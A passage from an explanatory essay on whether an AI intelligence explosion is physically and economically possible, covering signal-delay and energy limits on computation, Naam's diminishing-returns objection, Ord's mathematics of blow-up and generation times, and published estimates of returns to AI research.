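Memory takes up space, so one node with as much memory as a million nodes would be large. If a million memory cells are laid out in a square, 1,000 on each side, with a single processor in the middle, data from a typical cell has to travel several hundred cell-widths. If every cell has its own processor and needs data only from its neighbours, as in a weather simulation, the data travels one cell-width.

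The single processor can reduce the delay by fetching a block of data and doing as much as possible with it before fetching the next. Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation*, worked out how well such schedules can do for processors arranged in lines and grids, and showed that even the best schedule can't always remove the disadvantage. Because signals travel at a finite speed, some superlinear speedups are real, and the imitation argument isn't strictly true of physical machines.

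This probably makes little difference to teams of AI copies. All the copies use the same parameters, and each copy's node already holds them. A node that imitated 1,000 copies would have to fetch a different set of notes whenever it changed roles, but it could change roles rarely.

The speed of light also limits how many nodes can help with one problem. Markov reports a limit that David Fisher derived in 1988. In t steps, a signal can reach only the parts of the machine within t steps of its starting point. In three dimensions that is about t³ parts, and each can do at most t steps of work, so together they do about t⁴. A job of T steps therefore takes at least about

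t = T^(1/4) in three dimensions, or T^(1/3) on a flat surface.

For a job of 10¹² steps, at most about a billion processors can help, and they need at least 1,000 steps. For the 5×10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training run, the minimum on a flat machine is about 800 million steps, which would take less than a second at a billion steps per second. Training takes months because developers have far too few chips to approach this limit and much of the calculation has to happen in order, not because of the speed of light.

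### How large can a fast mind be?

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross a human brain. In a millisecond, light travels 300 kilometres through empty space and about 200 kilometres through optical fibre. A machine 200 kilometres across could therefore send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

That size works only if the machine thinks at human speed. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast, its signals have a thousandth of the time to arrive, so it can be only 200 metres across. At a million times human speed, it can be only 20 centimetres across.

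Real networks are slower than the speed of light allows. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, put the delay in a modern supercomputer's network at about a microsecond, a thousandth of the time a signal takes to cross a brain. Frontier, one of the largest supercomputers, covers 370 square metres, which light could cross in less than a tenth of a microsecond. Most of the delay must therefore come from switches and other equipment, which engineers can still improve.

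Signal delay limits how fast one copy of a language model can write. Suppose a model has 100 layers that must run in order, and engineers split each layer across all the chips. If the chips exchange results twice per layer, signals cross the machine 200 times for every token. The table counts only the time light takes to travel through optical fibre, and ignores the time taken by the switches and the calculations.

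| Distance across the machine | Time for one crossing | Most tokens per second for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 5 nanoseconds | 1,000,000 |
| 100 metres | 0.5 microseconds | 10,000 |
| 10 kilometres | 50 microseconds | 100 |
| 1,000 kilometres | 5 milliseconds | 1 |

A copy that writes ten words a second produces about 13 tokens a second, so with this design it couldn't run across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Engineers could instead put the first 50 layers in one data centre and the last 50 in the other. Signals would then travel between the centres only twice per token, and the copy could write up to 100 tokens a second, though it would still be slower than a machine in a single building.

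The amount of data often matters more than the distance. During training, chips must combine the adjustments each one calculates for the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of adjustments might take up two terabytes. A link that carries ten terabits a second would take 1.6 seconds to send it, hundreds of times longer than the five milliseconds the signal takes to travel 1,000 kilometres.

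Separate copies that communicate in text need far less capacity. A million copies that each write ten words a second produce about 60 megabytes a second in total, which would use about a twenty-thousandth of the same link's capacity. Data movement therefore limits the training and speed of one large model much more than it limits the number of copies that can work together. That would change if copies exchanged their internal states, as Davidson and Houlden suggest they might.

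Moving data is also a problem inside each chip. According to Karp and colleagues' figures, Nvidia's A100 can do about 150 operations in the time it takes to load one number from its main memory. Unless a program uses each number about 150 times after loading it, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

Karp and colleagues calculated how much faster three common types of computation would run if engineers could pack a billion times as much computing power into the same area. Even if signals travelled at the speed of light, two of the three would run no more than about 1,000 times as fast. The third, multiplying large tables of numbers, would speed up more because each number is used in many operations and so has to be moved less often. Language models spend most of their computation on this kind of multiplication, so they have more room to speed up than many scientific programs.

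Bilardi and Preparata (*Horizons of Parallel Computation*, 1993) conclude that a machine at the physical limits could keep growing only if each part connected to its neighbours, as in a grid. They also argue that it could not hide communication delays by giving its processors other work while they waited. The distant parts of an enormous single mind would then work largely independently, so the mind might come to resemble a team.

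### Getting rid of the heat

A compact machine keeps distances short but is harder to cool. A solid block of processors ten times as long, wide and high would produce 1,000 times as much heat but have only 100 times the surface to lose it from. If all the heat has to leave through the surface, the larger block can do only 100 times as much computing, so computing grows as volume to the power 2/3.

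Data centres avoid this by pumping air or liquid past every chip and spreading the machines across a floor. Returns can then stay linear, but the distances across the data centre grow. A floor that holds a hundred times as many machines is about ten times as long.

Heat has already changed the kind of hardware manufacturers build. According to Markov, Intel cancelled a four-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Manufacturers then kept processor speeds roughly constant and put several processors on each chip.

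They did this because slower processors can use much less energy for the same work. A circuit's power use is roughly proportional to its speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If a processor runs at half the speed and half the voltage, it uses an eighth of the power. Two such processors do as much work as the original with a quarter of the power, provided the work divides easily. Many slow copies of an AI can therefore do the same work as one fast copy with less energy. The voltage can't keep falling, though, because circuits become slow and unreliable when it is too low.

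### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information always produces some heat. The minimum for one bit is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per degree) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a bit can produce heat because the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the information in an erased bit must go either into another part of the computer's memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

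Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts Nvidia's H100 at about 4×10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. The chip draws about 700 watts, so each operation takes at least 1.8×10⁻¹³ joules, which is 60 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But one operation involves many bits, and if it erases 100 to 1,000 of them, the chip uses roughly 60,000 to 600,000 times the minimum.

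The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, about a ninth of what the H100 uses. That would also be thousands of times Landauer's minimum, so chips as efficient as the brain would still be far from the physical limit.

Computers can in principle go below Landauer's minimum by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and gives one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, any of three possible inputs could have produced it, so the gate has destroyed information. A *reversible* gate keeps enough information to run the calculation backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible gates can carry out any computation. Lloyd describes such a computer as borrowing energy for each operation and then returning it.

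Reversible computers have to store intermediate results and later take extra steps to undo them, and they still produce heat when they correct errors. Markov mentions experimental superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's minimum at four degrees above absolute zero, but apparently couldn't be scaled up. Ordinary chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, so reversible gates alone wouldn't save that energy.

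### The ultimate limits

Landauer's limit is about the energy a computer turns into heat. Another limit concerns the energy it contains. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most

2E / πħ

times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This works out at about 6×10³³ changes a second for each joule. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit from quantum theory, though Lloyd notes that critics thought he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

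Lloyd applied the Margolus–Levitin limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass became usable energy, it could carry out 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second, about 10³⁵ times as many as an H100. Dividing that energy among more processors wouldn't change the total, because each processor would become slower. At this limit, total computing power is exactly proportional to energy.

Jacob Bekenstein's limit applies to memory. The largest number of bits that can fit in a sphere of radius R containing energy E is

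2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where c is the speed of light. For Lloyd's computer this comes to more than 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's own estimate is much lower, about 2×10³¹ bits, because only a black hole would reach Bekenstein's limit.

Nobody could build this computer with any known technology. Its memory would be hotter than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. Each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine at the speed of light, so the computer would have to do almost all its work in parallel.

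Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. These limits are still far beyond any existing machine. Markov considers limits of this kind too loose to matter for practical computers.

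### Which limits come first?

One copy of a human-level AI that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 440 watts on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. A million copies would need 440 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A billion would need 440 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as the United States uses on average. Actual power use could be several times higher, because cooling adds to it and chips often run below 40% of their peak speed.

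One large developer could therefore run the first million copies, but running a thousand times as many would require either an enormous amount of construction or much more efficient computing. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, and the memory that AI chips need is scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

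Physical limits allow far more computation than this. If people used 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth to run chips at Landauer's minimum, and each operation erased 1,000 bits, the chips could do about 2×10⁴⁰ operations a year, enough to run 6×10¹⁷ human-level copies, or tens of millions for every person alive.

Using much more energy than that would cause heat problems, because a planet can cool only through its surface. If the energy came from nuclear fusion instead of sunlight, the waste heat would warm the Earth almost as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

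One per cent of Earth's sunlight is about 500 times the world's average electricity use. If AI now uses about 1% of that electricity, its power supply could grow 50,000-fold. If chips also became 100,000 times as efficient, AI could have five billion times as much computing power. That would add nearly 500 IQ points by the LessWrong essay's rough estimate of 50 for each factor of ten. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow that much in about 19 years.

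So physics allows a takeoff that lasts a year or two, but not decades of growth at the present rate on one planet without reversible computing. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion about economic growth of 30% a year or more. They find that people who expect physical limits to prevent it haven't shown how much growth those limits would allow. But they accept that land, energy and capital may be hard to increase quickly, which is one reason they aren't confident that such growth will happen.

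Near-term shortages also affect some forms of takeoff more than others. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, notes that too little physical infrastructure can limit how much AI people use without changing whether improvements in AI research build on each other. For example, making software more efficient requires no new chips or power stations. If Forethought is right that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a fixed supply of electricity could run 16 times as many copies after two years, even if the pace of doubling never increased.

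## Would diminishing returns stop AI from speeding up its own improvement?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to help bring about the next one sooner, so steady doubling is not enough. Many sceptics expect each improvement to take longer than the last, because each one may leave harder problems for the next researcher, human or AI. The outcome depends on whether improvements speed up research more than the harder problems slow it down.

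### An AI that builds a slightly better AI

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam bases a well-known version of the objection on chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't calculate exactly how most molecules behave, because the work grows too quickly with the number of electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need N² steps for a problem of size N, so doubling the size quadruples the work. Naam suggests that designing a mind of intelligence N might also take N² effort.

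Suppose an AI is twice as able as the whole team that made it. It puts in twice the effort but gets only √2, or about 1.41, times as far. Naam at first measured this from the makers' level, which made the new AI only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it (1.41 divided by 2). That can't be right, since an AI could match itself by making a copy. In the updated essay, the new AI is about 40% better than its designer, the next is 19% better still, and all the gains together amount to no more than one doubling.

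This result depends on the unstated assumptions that every AI has the same hardware and the same amount of time, and that every AI starts from scratch, without using the research that produced it. In the table, only one of these assumptions changes at a time, while the makers have a level of 1 and the difficulty is still Naam's N².

| Assumption | 1st AI | 2nd AI | 3rd AI | 4th AI | 10th AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
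| Start from scratch, fixed hardware | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Build on earlier research, fixed hardware | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Start from scratch, hardware doubles each time | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |

In the middle row, the makers do 4 units of research to reach level 2. The first AI works twice as fast and adds 8 units, for a total of 12, so the next AI reaches the square root of 12, or about level 3.5. This row is more realistic than Naam's because real researchers build on earlier work. It has no ceiling, but each AI is only about two levels better than the last, so progress is steady and doesn't accelerate. Growth becomes exponential if the hardware keeps doubling, but someone has to keep supplying it.

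### Which replies to Naam succeed?

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies to Naam that theories of computational difficulty usually concern the exact answer to the worst possible case. For example, programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest, even though this problem is supposed to become hopeless as the number of cities grows. Naam also named protein folding as a hard problem, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

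This reply rebuts the analogy with chemistry. AI researchers need better designs, not perfect ones, so the difficulty of exact chemistry is weak evidence about how hard their work is. But the reply doesn't show that AI research is easy or that it won't get harder.

Gwern also notes that theories of difficulty ignore *constant factors*. Two programs may both need work that grows as N², but one may run 100 times as fast because of better code or specialised chips. In Naam's version, making research 100 times as fast would raise the ceiling from 4 to 400 but not remove it.

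The reply about resources is stronger. Gwern objects that Naam holds the AI's computing power fixed, although a capable AI or its owner could get more. The table shows that adding computing power is enough to remove the ceiling. Growth then depends partly on how quickly the hardware supply can expand.

Another reply is that small advantages can have large consequences. Gwern calculated that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won a five-game match 99.8% of the time. A shipping company that cut its costs by 1% or 2% could gain a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains, and the returns to those extra neurons may well have diminished, but humans still came to dominate the planet.

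This shows that diminishing returns wouldn't make AI harmless or unimportant, but not that AI progress would accelerate, since an AI could defeat every competitor while improving at a constant pace. Gwern rightly points out that neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", required intelligence to grow forever. Improvements that stopped well above the human level would be enough.

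### The feedback equation

Economists often describe the loop with an equation for the speed of progress:

speed of progress = k·A^q.

Here A is the current level of technology, k is a constant, and q is the *feedback exponent*. If q is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. There are three possible outcomes:

- If q is below 1, A keeps growing, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.
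- If q is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year.
- If q is above 1, the percentage rises so quickly that A becomes infinite at a definite date.

Ord treats the prediction of infinite capability as a sign that the equation must stop being accurate before that date, though it might first describe a long period of very fast growth.

Naam's claim can be expressed with this equation. Suppose reaching level A takes a total of A^p units of research, and an AI at level A does research at speed A. The next level takes about p·A^(p−1) more units. The speed of progress is A divided by that amount, which is proportional to A^(2−p), so q is 2 − p. If p is 2, as Naam suggests, q is 0 and progress is steady. If p is 1, q is 1 and growth is exponential. Growth is explosive only if p is below 1.

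*Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 essay ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), expresses the same threshold in terms of doublings. If each doubling of an AI's quality takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes the same time, because the AI also works twice as fast after each one. If the work more than doubles, progress slows, and if it less than doubles, progress speeds up. Under Naam's N² rule, the work quadruples each time, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

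So Naam is right that, on fixed hardware, a takeoff can happen only if difficulty grows no faster than about linearly. The next section covers the empirical question of whether difficulty grows that slowly.

Exponential growth isn't necessarily fast. *Why AI may not foom* describes an AI that equals all the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research at a constant pace. It would add one year's worth of research per year, or about 1.25%, and would need more than 50 years to double its quality. But that rate depends on the assumption of 80 years of steady research. Forethought estimates that software efficiency already doubles about every six months. If so, an AI workforce would only have to maintain the current pace to keep doubling it that often.

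The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated when A becomes infinite. If A starts at 1 and k is 1, this happens at time 1/(q − 1), which is one unit of time if the exponent q is 2 and 100 units if it is 1.01. One unit is the time A would take to double if it kept growing at its initial speed.

The table compares several rules for the speed of progress. Five billion is roughly the factor by which AI's computing power could grow using 1% of Earth's sunlight and much better chips, as estimated in the previous section. The rules with logarithms add 1 so that progress can start at A = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

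| Speed of progress | Time until A = 1,000 | Time until A = 5 billion | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 999 | 5 billion | never |
| 1 + ln A | 149 | 224 million | never |
| √A | 61 | 141,000 | never |
| A | 6.9 | 22.3 | never |
| A^1.01 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 100 |
| A × (1 + ln A) | 2.1 | 3.1 | never |
| A² | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Growth with an exponent of 1.01 becomes infinite in finite time, but it takes nearly as long to reach five billion as growth with an exponent of 1, which never becomes infinite. Growth at speed A × (1 + ln A) never becomes infinite either, yet it reaches five billion more than six times as fast as growth with an exponent of 1.01. Whether or when growth becomes infinite is therefore a poor guide to how fast a real takeoff would be.

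### Where the logarithm enters

The rules 1 + ln A and A × (1 + ln A) both contain a logarithm, but the first gives growth slightly faster than linear, while the second gives *double-exponential* growth, in which even the percentage growth rate rises exponentially. People who say that returns to AI are logarithmic therefore need to specify which quantity grows with the logarithm of which.

Suppose a laboratory's hardware runs many copies of an AI, and returns to added copies are logarithmic, so each doubling of the copies adds the same number of discoveries per month. If each discovery lets the hardware run 100 more copies, the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of copies, and growth is slow.

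Software improvements usually increase the number of copies a laboratory can run by a percentage, rather than by a fixed amount. A trick that cuts the computation per copy by 10% makes room for about 111 more copies if the laboratory has 1,000, and about 111,000 more if it has a million. If A is the number of copies, then A grows at a rate proportional to A times the number of discoveries per month. With logarithmic returns, discoveries per month are proportional to log A, so the growth rate is proportional to A·log A.

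Logarithmic returns to nodes are therefore compatible with accelerating progress, but the acceleration would eventually end if discoveries got even slightly harder with each doubling of A. If each doubling made the next discovery 7% harder to find, percentage growth would still speed up at first, reaching about four times its initial rate by the time A had grown 8,000-fold. It would then slow, because the difficulty grows as a power of A and eventually overtakes any logarithm.

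Ord reaches A·log A differently. If each AI researcher's productivity grows with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, then together they make progress at speed A·log A. He notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this rule in 2003 because it gives very fast growth that never becomes infinite.

### When does growth become infinite?

To find out whether a rule leads to infinity, Ord adds up the time needed for every small gain. If the speed of progress at level A is f(A), a small gain dA takes dA / f(A), so the time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

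∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, A becomes infinite by a definite date. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero at every level of A, since A would stop growing at any level where f(A) was zero.

Doubling times illustrate the condition. When the speed is A², the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings take one unit in total. When the speed is A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

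When the speed is A·log A, the hundredth doubling takes about 1/100 of a unit of time and the thousandth about 1/1,000. The doublings keep getting faster, but their total time grows roughly like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10 but has no upper limit. A therefore never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Few equations of this kind produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in A·(log A)^1.01, makes growth become infinite in a finite time. If AI improved itself continuously, Ord would consider the in-between case little more than a curiosity.

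### Progress in rounds

But AI doesn't improve continuously. A laboratory has to design a new model, train it and test it before the model can help with research on its successor. Ord therefore describes progress as a series of rounds. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

With f(A) = A², the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, A is only 2 at that point. It then grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

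The only way around this is for the rounds to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round its *generation time*, a term from the study of population growth and epidemics. He takes an example from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which works in the same way as Yudkowsky's example of AI researchers who speed up their own computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take

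2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years.

If the researchers could use every small speed-up immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling, the total would be about 2.9 years.

Naam thinks the history of computer chips counts against the idea that AI would speed up its own improvement. Intel uses computers to design better computers, and although it has tens of thousands of staff and probably millions of processors, the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. But Intel's engineers didn't think faster when their computers got faster. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) relates computer speed V to knowledge W by V = e^W, so each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor.

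In Moravec's model, when a fixed number of people do the research, knowledge (W) grows at a constant rate and computing power (V) grows exponentially, much as Intel's chips did. When computers do all of the research, W grows at a rate proportional to V, and both become infinite within a finite time. The steady doubling that Naam observed is therefore what the model predicts for the period before computers take over the research. But the model leaves out diminishing returns. Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement.

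### Ord's theorem

Ord proves that, when progress comes in rounds, A becomes infinite at a definite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the generation times have an infinite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, each adding a finite gain, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, all the rounds finish by some date, and A passes every finite level by then.

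In Solomonoff's example, the generation times add up to four years and each gain is larger than the last, so both conditions hold. Constant gains, such as adding 1 to A in every round, would also be enough, and so would shrinking gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

The speed-up doesn't need to be exponential either. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that the total time for all generations would be finite if the nth generation of computers were n² times as fast as the first. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, the total time would have no limit.

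Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The total time for all the rounds is infinite in the first case, so A never becomes infinite. In the second case the total is finite, and A becomes infinite after about 100 units.

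These cases also show the limits of the theorem. Starting from 1, the process that multiplies A by 2^A reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in about two units of time. No physical machine could get that far. The process that adds 1/n has barely reached 20 after 18 units. For a real laboratory, the first few rounds matter far more than what would happen after infinitely many.

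### Why a change of scale doesn't matter

As the earlier chess ratings showed, exponential progress can look steady on a logarithmic scale. But Ord finds that if progress reaches infinity, it also does so on a logarithmic scale.

In Moravec's model, W is the logarithm of V. Suppose computers take over the research at time 0 and V becomes infinite at time 1. At time 0.9, V has grown tenfold and W has risen from 0 to 2.3. At time 0.999, V has grown a thousandfold and W is 6.9. W grows much more slowly than V, but it also passes every finite level before time 1, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

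Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. If A grows double-exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, so two people could agree on every fact about an AI's progress and still disagree about whether it was faster than exponential. They would agree about whether it led to infinity, unless one of them used a measure with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

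Ord's result doesn't depend on much of the argument over whether intelligence grows with compute or with its logarithm. Generation times are measured in months, so they are the same however anyone scores intelligence. The scores matter only for whether the gains have a limit, and taking logarithms doesn't change that.

### How short can a generation get?

If every round takes at least some minimum time, infinitely many rounds can't fit into a finite time, so A can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely.

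Hertling (2014), who expected human-level AI fairly soon, made an early version of this argument in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam. Hertling imagines that the first such AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself to test. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour to check that nothing else has got worse. Testing the ideas one after another would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years.

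Hertling assumes that the AI is too large to run many tests at once. That seems too pessimistic today, because developers test many ideas on small models and the cluster that trains a leading model can run many copies of it. But some steps can't be split up and run in parallel. Forethought regards the months it may take to train each new generation as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with limited computing power for experiments.

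AI could shorten training. Ord discusses a scenario, also from Forethought, in which each AI makes training slightly faster for its successor, so the time between generations keeps falling. He expects that time to reach a minimum eventually.

Some self-improvement loops are already much faster than training. An AI agent can rewrite its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing better training for the next model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Ord doubts that the fastest loops alone could sustain an explosion, because they improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably run out of useful changes soon.

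Burtsev calculates how much a fixed delay slows the loop. His model has a *reproduction number*, like an epidemic's, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. When this number is above 1, which roughly corresponds to a feedback exponent above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

More researchers and chips make these effects grow faster only up to a point. If the reproduction number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effects can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does. The laboratory can exceed that rate only by shortening the cycle or raising the reproduction number.

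Diminishing returns inside each laboratory may not stop acceleration across the whole field, because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains just as much from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but Burtsev's formula gives the pair a reproduction number of 1.2.

### The phases of an explosion

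Ord combines these limits into a plausible course for an intelligence explosion. While people do all the research, progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and progress becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, improvements run out and progress levels off.

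This assumes that every generation improves A by the same factor. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, A would become infinite after ten years. With a minimum of three months, about as long as a large training run, growth would speed up for nearly eight years and then continue at 16-fold a year.

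The minimum generation length matters less if A can't grow very far. Suppose growth stops after 33 doublings, which is slightly more than a factor of five billion. Those doublings would take 33 years if every generation lasted a year, 12.5 years with the three-month minimum, just under ten years with a one-month minimum, and 9.7 years with no minimum. A one-month minimum prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays the last doubling by only about three months.

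Progress might level off well before an AI is as intelligent as the laws of physics allow. Ord lists several possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. With limited data, an AI could become extremely good at subjects where it has plenty and stay mediocre at others. The starting system may also have flaws that stop the process early. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

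### What could measurements show?

Even a very good measurement of the loop covers only part of its course. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the idea of an intelligence explosion lack support. Among other arguments, the paper criticizes Chalmers's case for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers notes that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper, the main problem is that this evidence covers only a small range of ability, and the relationship might not hold far beyond it.

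Ord's mathematics supports this criticism but creates the same problem for sceptics. The blow-up condition depends on every level of A up to infinity, so returns over a limited range can't prove that an explosion will continue or rule out one that starts later. He still counts a measured feedback exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against.

A rising growth rate also doesn't prove that an AI measure is heading for infinity, though an economist using the standard equation might conclude that it was. If the measure grew by 10% in the first month and its growth rate then rose by ten percentage points every month, it would grow about 310-fold in the first year and roughly 80 million-fold in two years, but it would never become infinite.

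Exponents of 0.9 and 1.1, on either side of the threshold, lead to completely different long-run outcomes, but researchers can't yet measure AI ability precisely enough to tell the two exponents apart reliably. Generation times are easier to measure, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

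## Do measured returns in AI research reach the threshold?

Economists can only estimate the feedback exponent indirectly, from two effects that are partly visible in the history of research. Laboratories lose output when many researchers work at once, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### Jones's law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that most models of the feedback loop now use. In Tadepalli's version for AI,

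speed of progress = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant. The duplication penalty λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. The new term is *idea difficulty*, β (beta), which determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, so the rate halves if β is 1 and falls by about 30% if β is 0.5.

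Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many copies, so R rises in proportion to A. The speed of progress is then proportional to

A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

The feedback exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as a ratio, the *returns to research*:

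r = λ/β.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

During steady growth, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past growth without knowing λ or β, which helps because published estimates of λ vary widely.

Forethought calculates how fast efficiency would grow at different values of r if the first doubling after full automation took a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet efficiency still grows about 30-fold in the first year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. These figures exclude duplication. With λ at 0.6 and r still at 3, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Duplication therefore slows the acceleration, but for a given r it doesn't change the threshold.

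### Published estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's roughest example covers computer algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

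Narrower fields have better data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil and colleagues, 2024) analyses chess programs, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) covers language models and computer vision. The table uses figures collected by Tadepalli, plus Forethought's estimate for fixed hardware.

| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
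| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | several fields, with adjustments | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, hardware fixed | the same | none given | 0.5–2 |

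Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to AI research and the most favourable to an explosion. Forethought adjusted its own range using judgement rather than measurement. It raised the range because the efficiency data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining, each of which might double r. It then lowered the range because past researchers had more computing power every year.

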